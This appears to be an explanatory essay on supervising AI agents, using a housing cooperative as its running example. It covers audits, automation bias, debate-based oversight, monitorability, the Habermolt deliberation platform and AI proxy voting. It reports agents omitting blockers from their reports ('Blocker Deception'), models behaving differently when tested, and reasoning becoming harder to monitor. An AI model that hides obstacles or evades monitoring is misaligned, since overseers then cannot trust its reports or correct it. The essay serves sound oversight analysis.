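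### The right to decide and the ability to decide

A vote on every large job gives the members formal authority, the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why real authority, effective control over decisions, may stay with the agent. The principal can always overrule the agent, but if the agent knows much more and its aims are not too different, a sensible principal accepts its proposals for fear of choosing something worse.

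In their model, the principal finds out what the options are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. The principal's best option is worth B. The agent's favourite option is worth αB to the principal on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their aims agree. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, the principal can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

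The first term covers cases where the principal is informed and chooses for itself. The second covers cases where only the agent is informed and the principal accepts its proposal. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

Suppose the best repair plan is worth £10,000 to the cooperative, α is 0.6, and the agent understands the options 90% of the time. If the members understand the options only 10% of the time, they make 10% of the decisions and the agent makes 81%, although the members can veto any of them. The expected value is £5,860 per decision. If the members studied the options enough to understand them half the time, it would rise to £7,700, so the extra study is worth up to £1,840 per decision.

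The agent's proposal is worth £6,000 on average to uninformed members and refusing it is worth nothing, so they approve it every time. They have only formal authority, because they can veto a proposal but cannot judge it.

Several features of a cooperative make this worse. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal loses real authority when it has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent, or when several owners share the benefit of stepping in. For example, an hour spent checking an invoice might save a 100-member cooperative £500, or £5 per member. A member who values an hour at £20 will leave the check to somebody else, although the group would be £480 better off if that member did it. The cooperative can solve this by paying someone to check.

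Close supervision can also weaken people's motivation. The agent's reward for finding a good project is proportional to 1 − E, because an informed principal may overrule the agent. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces that reward by 44%, so a human manager may stop looking for good projects. A program's effort does not fall in this way, so the cooperative has less reason to supervise the program less closely.

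The agent may not give the members the information they lack. According to Aghion and Tirole, an agent whose aims are different enough from its principal's may share less when the principal keeps the right to decide, because the principal could use the information to overrule it. When their aims are close, the principal's keeping that right can encourage the agent to share. The members therefore get the least information when the agent's aims have drifted from theirs, which is when they need it most. They can reduce this risk by having the surveyor send the report directly to the treasurer.

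### Inspections and complaints

Legislators face the same problem with government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two solutions, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, the legislature looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. With fire alarms, it sets up ways for citizens and interest groups to watch the agency and complain, such as access to the agency's records or the right to challenge a decision in court.

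In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik summarises the argument that legislators prefer fire alarms (oversight prompted by complaints) because other people do the watching and report only what voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the small number of inspections by Congress did not mean it was neglecting its duty. In practice, Congress also does a great deal of oversight without waiting for a complaint.

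For the cooperative, a monthly review of the agent's invoices is a patrol, and a form on which residents can report a bad repair is an alarm. The alarm takes little effort to run and works well for the night-shift nurse, who notices at once when somebody drills at nine in the morning. It works badly for an overcharge of £1,000, which costs each member £10, or for damp that will stay hidden behind the plaster for another three years. It also misses preferences that members have not yet formed. A member who has never thought about heat pumps will not object when the agent orders a gas boiler. Patrols can catch all of these problems if the inspector knows what to look for.

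Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, add a third source of information, the agent's own report. The agent knows the most but may be reluctant to reveal it, while a third party may have its own reasons to mislead the legislature. Lupia and McCubbins argue that delegation becomes abdication when the agent knows so much more than the legislators that they cannot tell its helpful actions from its harmful ones, and so do not know whether to use their power to reward it or to punish it.

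#### Which complaints to believe

The people who complain have a stake in the decision. Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the winners and losers from a regulation usually hold more extreme views than either the legislature or the agency, so their reports are not automatically credible. According to Lupia and McCubbins, a report is more believable if making it takes effort or money, if the person would be penalized for lying, or if the person is known to want what the legislature wants.

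Suppose 10% of the agent's decisions about the roof are bad. The top-floor member complains about 90% of the bad decisions and 80% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, her complaint raises the probability that a decision was bad from 10% to only 11%. If the complaint form required photographs and an hour's work, she might complain about 70% of the bad decisions and 10% of the good ones. A complaint would then raise the probability to 44%.

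But that hour also discourages the nurse, who has less time than the top-floor member and may have a better case. A gentler approach relies on another of Bawn's observations, that legislators generally know what an interest group wants even when they are unsure of the facts. Everyone in the building knows that the top-floor member wants money spent on the roof. If she complains that the agent has spent too much on it, or if she and the ground-floor owners object to the same decision, the treasurer should look into it immediately. Complaints should also go to a person, because an agent that reads and summarises them influences what its supervisors hear.

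### What an audit can find

An audit of randomly chosen actions does not rely on anyone complaining. Suppose a fraction p of the agent's actions misrepresent the members, meaning that the members would reject them if they knew the facts. The probability that n random checks include at least one such action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, 20 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reaching 95% takes 59 checks.

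| Share of actions that misrepresent the members | Found by 20 checks | Found by 59 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of actions, as long as the agent has taken many more actions than the auditor samples. A cooperative with 500 flats would need about the same 59 checks as one with 100. But auditors can easily overrate a clean result. If 20 checks find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 checks would find nothing wrong about one time in twenty.

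The last row shows why audits cannot protect against rare disasters. If one action in a thousand is ruinous, such as filling the cellar with concrete when it should have stayed open, a 59-check audit will probably miss it. The members do better to prevent such actions with a limit, for example a required vote before any permanent structural work.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every bad action they check. An auditor who recognises only half of the bad actions has a 40% chance of finding one in 20 checks, and needs 119 checks to reach 95%. The auditor also needs a standard to judge by. A rule such as "three quotes for every job" is easy to check. To judge a choice between a five-year and a thirty-year roof repair, the auditor could show the papers to a few randomly chosen members and ask whether they accept the decision, but those members may well disagree with each other.

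#### When the agent changes after the audit

The agent passes 59 checks in January. In June it rewrites one of its tools, and from then on a fifth of its actions misrepresent the members. The January result still correctly describes the agent as it was then, but it doesn't cover the new tool. The simulated customer-service agent would also have passed an audit at round 50, but its behaviour suddenly worsened after round 60.

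An audit loses value quickly even if big changes to the agent are fairly uncommon. If the chance of a big change is 10% each month, the probability that none has happened is 53% after six months and 28% after a year.

A cooperative that can afford 60 checks a year could make five a month instead of doing them all in January. If the bad rate jumps to 20% at the end of June, the five July checks have a 67% chance of finding a problem, and the July and August checks together have an 89% chance. A single January audit would not find it until the next January. If the bad rate is only 5%, one month's checks have a 23% chance of finding a problem, but if the agent's behaviour stays steady, a full year's checks have the same 95% chance as the single audit. The members should also order extra checks whenever the agent gets a new model, a new tool or new standing instructions.

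A spending limit reduces the cost of detecting a problem late. If the agent can spend at most £5,000 a month and misspends a fifth of that, the expected loss before the monthly checks detect the problem is about £1,500.

Testing the agent on invented jobs is less reliable than sampling its real ones. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models can behave differently in tests than in use, and argue that auditing one agent can miss problems that arise when several interact. If contractors start using agents to bid for the cooperative's work, the auditor will need to compare prices across jobs, because each invoice may look reasonable by itself.

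### How well people review automated work

Experiments on human reviewers suggest that an auditor who misses half the problems is a realistic assumption. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated system's advice against other evidence, or to overlook problems the system does not flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for students without an aid. Some users also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

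Expertise reduces, but does not remove, the tendency to accept an AI system's wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the radiologists' answers were correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45% for very experienced ones. A cooperative's treasurer reviewing a structural report is probably more like the inexperienced radiologists.

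Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better, which is the situation of supervisors who know less than their agent. Most of these experiments measured the accuracy of single decisions, but supervisors are also there to prevent serious harm, which can justify some loss of average accuracy.

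#### Tests with agents

Supervising an agent is harder than checking a single suggestion, because an early mistake can affect every later step. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use agents for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution, but people easily trusted wrong plans that looked plausible.

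Better displays have not solved the problem of supervising an agent that knows more than its supervisors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of a computer-using agent. Reading the agent's list of actions was cumbersome. A new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. For an auditor, greater confidence without greater accuracy may be worse than no improvement, because a confident auditor has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

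People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is sensible if they can tell when something is going wrong, but usage records cannot show how many errors they missed.

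### Laws that require a human overseer

Governments had begun to require human oversight well before AI agents were common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies, including ones that covered risk scores for criminal defendants. Green argued that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies then make matters worse by giving faulty algorithms an appearance of safety and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseer. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned oversight works, and then letting the public review the case.

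Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly reflects this research. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

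A designer can give the overseer formal authority by adding a button that reverses or stops the agent's actions. Real authority comes from understanding, noticing and interpreting, the abilities that people lacked in the experiments. Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since Skitka and colleagues' students knew that their instruments were more reliable than the aid and still made mistakes. Article 14 names the right abilities, which is better than only requiring a human in the loop, but it doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

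For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught half the errors, two would catch 75%. The gain will be smaller if both reviewers find the same wrong answer convincing, which automation bias makes likely.

A maintenance agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the cooperative could still apply Green's test to its own auditor. Someone could plant ten faulty invoices in the pile and count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds five, the members need either roughly 119 checks instead of 59 or a better auditor.

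### Giving the overseer an AI assistant

Another remedy is to give the overseer an assistant that knows more. Finding a fault is often harder than confirming one that someone else has found, so a second model could write a critique for the overseer to check. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise computer code. On naturally occurring errors in a language model's code, reviewers preferred the trained critic's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false reports.

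In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend against an opponent who has a reason to expose it. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the full text and could support their arguments with quotations verified by software. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Language model judges did so 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without.

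Part of that gain comes from hearing from someone who has read the story. Comparing debate with a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, is a stricter test. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debates between AI systems than after advice from one system.

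Results are weaker when the debaters' advantage is skill rather than access to a text. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat a single adviser across tasks that included mathematics and coding, but outside the reading tasks it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested weaker models overseeing stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, enough to win about ten out of eleven even contests, the overseer's estimated success rate was 52% in debate but only 9% to 14% in the other three games. These experiments used models that are now old, and the games are simplified, so the size of the difference between debate and the other games is more informative than the exact percentages.

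The cooperative could use debate to help choose between a gas boiler and a heat pump. Two models would each argue for one option, quoting the surveyor's report, and the treasurer would check the quotations. This could reveal an error in a running-cost estimate, but it could not settle whether members should pay more now for lower bills later, because that question has no correct answer. Debating it might still help members form a view, though the more persuasive model would have some influence on that view.

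### Agents that are becoming harder to monitor

A model can also monitor the agent continuously and alert a person when something looks wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many monitors, like the one Das and colleagues built, read the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which may reveal a mistake or an unauthorised plan before any money has moved.

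That advantage is shrinking. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that pre-release tests of frontier models show several of the properties that make agents monitorable weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

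OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that learned to predict text better in initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. This trend therefore seems to be a side effect of ordinary progress, so it is unlikely to reverse by itself.

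The loss affects more than live monitoring. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. An investigator asking why the agent chose a certain contractor also relies on the record of its reasoning. Spending limits and votes on permanent work are less affected, because they do not require anyone to understand the agent's reasons.

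#### What a report leaves out

Most members will see only the agent's monthly report, not its reasoning. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) compares agents to employees who hide bad news from their superiors, or report only good news, to protect their image or avoid punishment. An agent may leave something out without such a motive, but the members would be just as misinformed.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

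In the cooperative, the heating engineer might be unable to get into six flats, and the agent might report only that the annual boiler service is complete. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the invoice, and the six households might not complain until winter. The members can require the agent to list in every report what it could not do, and the treasurer can ask the engineer for a signed list of the flats he visited.

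## A public platform where AI representatives deliberate: what its records show

When an agent states a member's opinion, only that member can say whether it is right. Habermolt, a public website where AI representatives debate and vote on their users' behalf, has recorded how often people check the opinions their agents state. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the site during a 2026 research fellowship and described it with three colleagues in a paper, *Habermolt*, that May. By then it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent.

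Like the Habermas Machine, the site is meant to find a single statement that a group can accept, but its users don't have to take part in any of the debate.

### From an interview to a winning statement

A new user chats with an agent instructed to keep its messages short and ask one question at a time. The agent decides which answers to save in its memory, a free-text document about the user that it takes into every debate.

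The user also sets how often the agent looks for new debates. Each time, the agent reads the open debates and, without consulting the user, joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent the user. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name. It is instructed to take a clear position in the first sentence and avoid phrases such as "on the other hand". If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it has no clear position. Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, in which case it interviews them on the topic first.

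Agents can read all the opinions in a debate. If an important position seems to be missing, an agent may write a candidate statement, which proposes a position for the whole group. Every agent ranks all the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method determines the winner.

A statement wins if it beats every other one head-to-head. The method is more useful when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Suppose the agents of the housing cooperative's 100 members rank three statements: "Repair the roof first", "Build the playground first" and "Add to savings first".

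| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Roof | Playground | Savings |
| 35 | Playground | Savings | Roof |
| 25 | Savings | Roof | Playground |

The roof beats the playground by 65 to 35, the playground beats savings by 75 to 25, and savings beat the roof by 60 to 40. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a way to break such circles by also counting indirect wins. The roof has a path to savings through the playground, and a path is as strong as the smallest majority along it, here 65. The strongest path from savings back to the roof is the direct win, at 60, so the roof ranks above savings. It also ranks above the playground, by 65 to 60, and wins. With three statements, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities.

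Schulze also proves that near-copies of one statement cannot change the result for the others, which is useful on a site where language models write the candidate statements. The method does not stop someone from sending in several agents to sway the outcome, a possibility Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*.

Debates have no rounds. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the site recalculates the winner after every edit. When an agent adds a statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, not last as under Schulze's own rule for incomplete ballots. Agents can move it later.

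Starting a new statement in the middle of people's rankings can favour it when the existing statements divide people, although the founders call the middle an unbiased starting position. If a fourth statement took second place in all 100 rankings above, it would beat the roof by 60 to 40, the playground by 65 to 35 and savings by 75 to 25, so it would win before anyone but its author had considered it. The advantage should shrink as the list of statements grows.

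### Opinions written from memory

To see whether agents were expressing their users' own views, *Habermolt* measured how similar the opinions in each debate were. Software turned each opinion into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with a score of 1 for the closest possible match. The external agents in the table are those users ran themselves and connected to the site.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
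|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| External agent | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

The most likely explanation is that the model's own views fill the gaps in an agent's memory. Suppose the agent for the cooperative's night-shift nurse joins a debate on how to govern AI, and its memory records only that she dislikes morning drilling. It has to take a clear position, so it writes what the model would normally write about AI. If the same model represents fifty other people, the opinions it writes for them will be much the same. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

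Agents have an instruction to admit when they have no clear position, but the same model also judges whether its memory is sufficient. Nearly all the agents in that debate had what the researchers counted as a substantial memory, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences, which may have had nothing to do with AI. Longer memories did not help either, and were associated with slightly more similar opinions (a correlation of 0.15). That is less surprising if a memory has to cover the topic to be useful, since a long record of someone's views on housing is no guide to their views on AI.

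External agents probably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike, which suggests that different models share similar defaults. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports direct evidence of this from an experiment in which groups of five AI agents answered the surveys from 12 citizens' assemblies. The average distance between two members' answers was about 6.5 for the agents and 18.8 for the human participants. Mixing models from different companies raised the agents' average only to about 9.5.

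Those agents didn't represent anyone, so their results show how models behave without information about a user. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave agents value profiles based on real participants' answers to the same surveys, and the distance rose to 27.7. So models can express different views when given relevant information, which is consistent with the topic interview result. But 27.7 is well above the human figure, so more varied opinions are not necessarily more accurate.

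The gap between memory and interviews has other possible explanations. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may hold stronger or more unusual views than other users, or choose more divisive topics. The similarity score reflects subject and wording as well as position, so "ban social media for under-15s" and "do not ban social media for under-15s" could score as very similar. Some users may also agree with one another.

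The interview can also shape the opinion. Low and Duys describe a parent in the debate on banning social media for under-15s. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A better test would have an agent write an opinion from memory, then interview the same user on the topic with balanced questions and write a second opinion. The user would then say which is closer to their view.

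### Acceptable statements and usable ones

The researchers wanted winning statements that agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten debates. Three methods had a model read all the opinions and write one statement, each with different instructions. Two used the site's own statements and rankings, one with the Schulze method and one with the Bradley–Terry model. In the other five, agents or a judge chose from a specially written list of statements.

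Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the scoring. For each agent, a judge read the user's profile and the agent's opinion, then chose between the method's statement and one a model wrote from basic instructions. The judges also rated how usable each statement was, from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the ten methods, with GPT's score first and Claude's second.

| Method | Preferred to the basic statement | Usability |
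|---|---|---|
| Site's statements, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Site's statements, Bradley–Terry | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Model-written list, agents rank it | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Most disagreeable statement on a list | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that the two aims conflict, because a statement that names who must do what by when gives some people a reason to object that a vague one does not. That is plausible, but the measured size of the conflict depended on which model was the judge. With GPT as judge, the specific statements lost about three quarters of the comparisons. With Claude as judge, they did nearly as well as the site's own winners and were rated much more usable. Ten debates with no ratings from users are too little evidence to tell which judge was more accurate.

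The scoring may also have favoured the site's method. Agents developed the site's statements over weeks, while the rival methods produced theirs in a single run. The judges also compared statements with opinions the agents wrote. If many of those opinions were the model's default, a statement close to that default would look representative even if the users disagreed with it.

The winning statements were not very usable by either judge's standard. A score of 2 means a statement gives a direction but leaves out who will act and how anyone will enforce it. The cooperative could end up with another statement as vague as "look after the building". *Habermolt* suggests having a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. But the rewrite would add commitments that nobody had ranked, so the members should vote on the new version.

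Some users may also have more influence than others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,947 debates in which agents represented simulated people and a separate agent drafted a budget. Agents pulled the budget closer to their person's wishes when instructed to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. People represented by Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those represented by Mistral Large had the least. On Habermolt each agent submits one ranking, so long messages probably matter less there, but a persuasive opinion could still affect which statements other agents write.

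### A right of revision that few people used

Habermolt relies on its users to correct their agents' mistakes. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

The agents may have been wrong about some of the other 83. Eight revisions could mean that agents misrepresented 10% of users and nearly all of those users noticed, or that agents misrepresented 90% and a tenth of those users noticed. Distinguishing between these cases would require asking a random sample of users whether their agents had represented their opinions correctly.

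Low stakes probably explain much of the inactivity. The users were volunteers, and the launch page for *Habermolt* listed debates on AI adoption and on whether democracy was a mistake. It also suggested using private debates to choose a restaurant. According to a directory entry, the platform "looks like a meme site" by design. Low and Duys think people do not bother to check their agents when the outcome will change nothing.

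The records therefore show that a well-designed correction page does not by itself lead people to check, and that certain errors occur in a working system. They cannot show how often the cooperative's members would check an agent that was spending their money, and they provide little evidence about people who would never sign up for such a site. People might make more corrections when the stakes are higher, but any errors they missed would do more harm.

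#### What people corrected

Users could tell their agent what was wrong with an opinion and ask for a rewrite. The researchers examined 12 such exchanges, about half of which followed an email inviting users to review opinions that seemed likely to be wrong. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position the agent had left out or asked for simpler language.

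The site's instructions may have caused some of these errors, because they tell agents to take a clear position and forbid them to present both sides. Several users were putting back the qualifications that this rule removes. The rewrites did not always work. One user objected to a case for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. Users saved a new version in nine of the 12 exchanges, two of them after making substantial changes by hand.

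#### Errors, changed minds and past opinions

When a user edits an opinion, the edit doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. *Habermolt* proposes asking the user which it was. A mistake needs correcting everywhere the agent repeated it, while a change of mind doesn't make earlier opinions wrong. Some users won't know which it was. For example, a user who had no view on heat pumps until she read her agent's opinion may be unsure whether she is correcting the agent or disagreeing with it for the first time.

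A correction usually updates the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but it does not change opinions the agent has already given in other debates. The user has to find and edit each one by hand. With about 15 opinions per agent, one wrong line in the memory could affect many debates, and a more active agent leaves more opinions to check.

The researchers suggest more frequent reminders, prompts while people are already on the site, and extra warnings about opinions likely to be wrong. The site already sends a weekly email about the riskiest recent action, which a model identifies by comparing each action with the user's memory. That comparison could miss the main problem, because an opinion can't contradict the memory on a subject the memory doesn't cover. More reminders would also produce more routine approvals, since people reviewing automated work often miss its errors.

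Their proposal to restructure the memory is more promising. It would replace the single block of text with separate entries, each linked to the opinions it influenced. If the nurse's agent had recorded that she opposes all building work, she could correct that entry and see every opinion that relied on it. The site could also identify any opinion not linked to an entry and hold it back until the user answered a question. This would prevent some errors without relying on anyone to revise them later.

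### What people lose when an agent deliberates for them

An agent leaves its user out of the discussion even if it never misrepresents them. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that people have to take part themselves to reconsider their preferences, develop empathy and justify their views to one another. They cite studies in which people who deliberated learned more about the issues, became less hostile to their opponents and were more willing to accept decisions they disliked. They conclude that AI should help people deliberate rather than do it for them. Low and Duys accept that much of the value lies in the process of deliberating, and that people could lose the habit of arguing things through.

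The best test so far comes from Anthis and colleagues, who had 746 Americans divide budgets between AI safety priorities in three ways. People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On these ratings, having a representative closed only a little over half of the gap between the single system and direct discussion, compared with 68% on a separate satisfaction questionnaire.

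People's own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Proxies may therefore preserve most of the change of mind, though some of the change may be inconsistency, since no comparison group simply answered twice. The participants also gave ratings while their agent's discussion was under way, whereas Habermolt users may never read their agents' discussions. People who took part directly were also talking to machines, so the experiment could not measure what people gain from having to answer one another. One participant felt "steamrolled" through their agent, and another complained of having no agency.

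Agents also don't seem to do this work among themselves. In Flechtner's comparison, people's answers moved closer together during deliberation, while the AI agents' answers stayed about as far apart or moved slightly further apart. The agents with value profiles began with more varied views than people did. After discussion, they agreed more about which considerations mattered, but no more about what to do. The comparison was a pilot that covered only three topics and two models. On Habermolt, agents read opinions and write statements but don't otherwise argue with one another.

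How much discussion a cooperative would lose by using agents depends on who would otherwise have taken part. If 20 of its 100 members attend general meetings, giving agents to the other 80 takes no discussion away from anyone, provided the 20 keep coming. If those 20 start sending agents too, the nurse may never get to explain to her neighbours why the drilling matters to her. The absent members would also have to agree to let their agents' votes count, since, as Low and Duys acknowledge, predicting how someone would vote is not the same as having a mandate to vote for them.

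## AI voting for investors and token holders

Investment funds already vote on behalf of millions of people who have never said how they want to vote. A share in a company usually carries a vote on matters such as who sits on the board and how much the chief executive earns. When someone invests through a fund, the asset manager that runs it normally casts those votes. In this arrangement, called proxy voting, the asset manager acts as a trustee using its own judgment rather than as a delegate following investors' instructions.

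Fund investors generally hand over their voting rights with their money, unlike the absent member of the housing cooperative, who has not agreed to let anyone vote for her. American law governs how fund managers use those rights. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traces today's practice to a 1988 letter from the Department of Labor. The letter told pension managers that voting their clients' shares was part of their fiduciary duty and that they had to vote only in the interests of the people in the pension plan. The SEC adopted a rule based on a similar principle in 2003, and nearly all managers now promise to vote on everything.

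BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports that the company voted on 154,110 proposals in the year to June 2026, with a stewardship team of just over 60 people. That is roughly 2,500 proposals per team member.

Many managers therefore pay proxy advisers, firms that research proposals, recommend how to vote and handle the paperwork. Two of them, ISS and Glass Lewis, had about 97% of the market by 2024, according to Banking Dive. Advisers also helped with conflicts of interest. A manager that wants a company's business has a reason not to vote against that company's directors, and the SEC once indicated that managers could avoid this problem by outsourcing the vote. Daly regrets this because it helped a few firms gain influence over companies they owned no shares in.

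### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business told clients that it would replace proxy advisers with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ for votes at US companies. Banking Dive quotes a memo saying that the system would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. A spokesperson said the change would be complete in the first quarter.

Reports differ on how much the system does. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* says it covers all aspects of US voting. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system manages the voting process and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose the investments.

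J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) leave voting decisions with people. Committees that include senior staff approve rules that determine the vote on some questions, and staff can override a rule when a company's circumstances justify it. Staff consider votes on executive pay, mergers, and environmental and social proposals case by case. An employee called the proxy administrator decides whether to send such a vote to the portfolio managers or whether the firm's experience with similar votes is enough to settle it. Portfolio teams may also cast opposing votes on behalf of their own clients.

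The people with formal authority over the votes have real authority only to the extent that they are informed. When they vote at US companies, the guidelines restrict them to the firm's own research. If Proxy IQ produces most of that research, they have no outside recommendation to compare it with. Torrenzano (2026) warns in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan may be taking over the old gatekeepers' role.

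Moving the advice in-house also brings back the conflict of interest that outsourcing was meant to avoid. The guidelines partly address this by letting the bank send conflicted votes to an outside service. Outside services may also decide the votes of certain index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index. The memo's statement that the bank had ended "any reliance on external proxy advisors" for US votes therefore seems too broad.

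The guidelines' description of the voting process does not mention Proxy IQ or AI. Neither that description nor the published parts of the memo reveal which model the system uses, what instructions it follows, how accurate it was in testing or how often portfolio managers reject its recommendations.

#### The 2026 voting season

By the end of August each year, American funds must report on Form N-PX how they voted in the 12 months to 30 June. The form therefore covers JPMorgan's votes from its first spring with Proxy IQ. But it does not include Proxy IQ's recommendations, so it cannot show when a portfolio manager overruled them.

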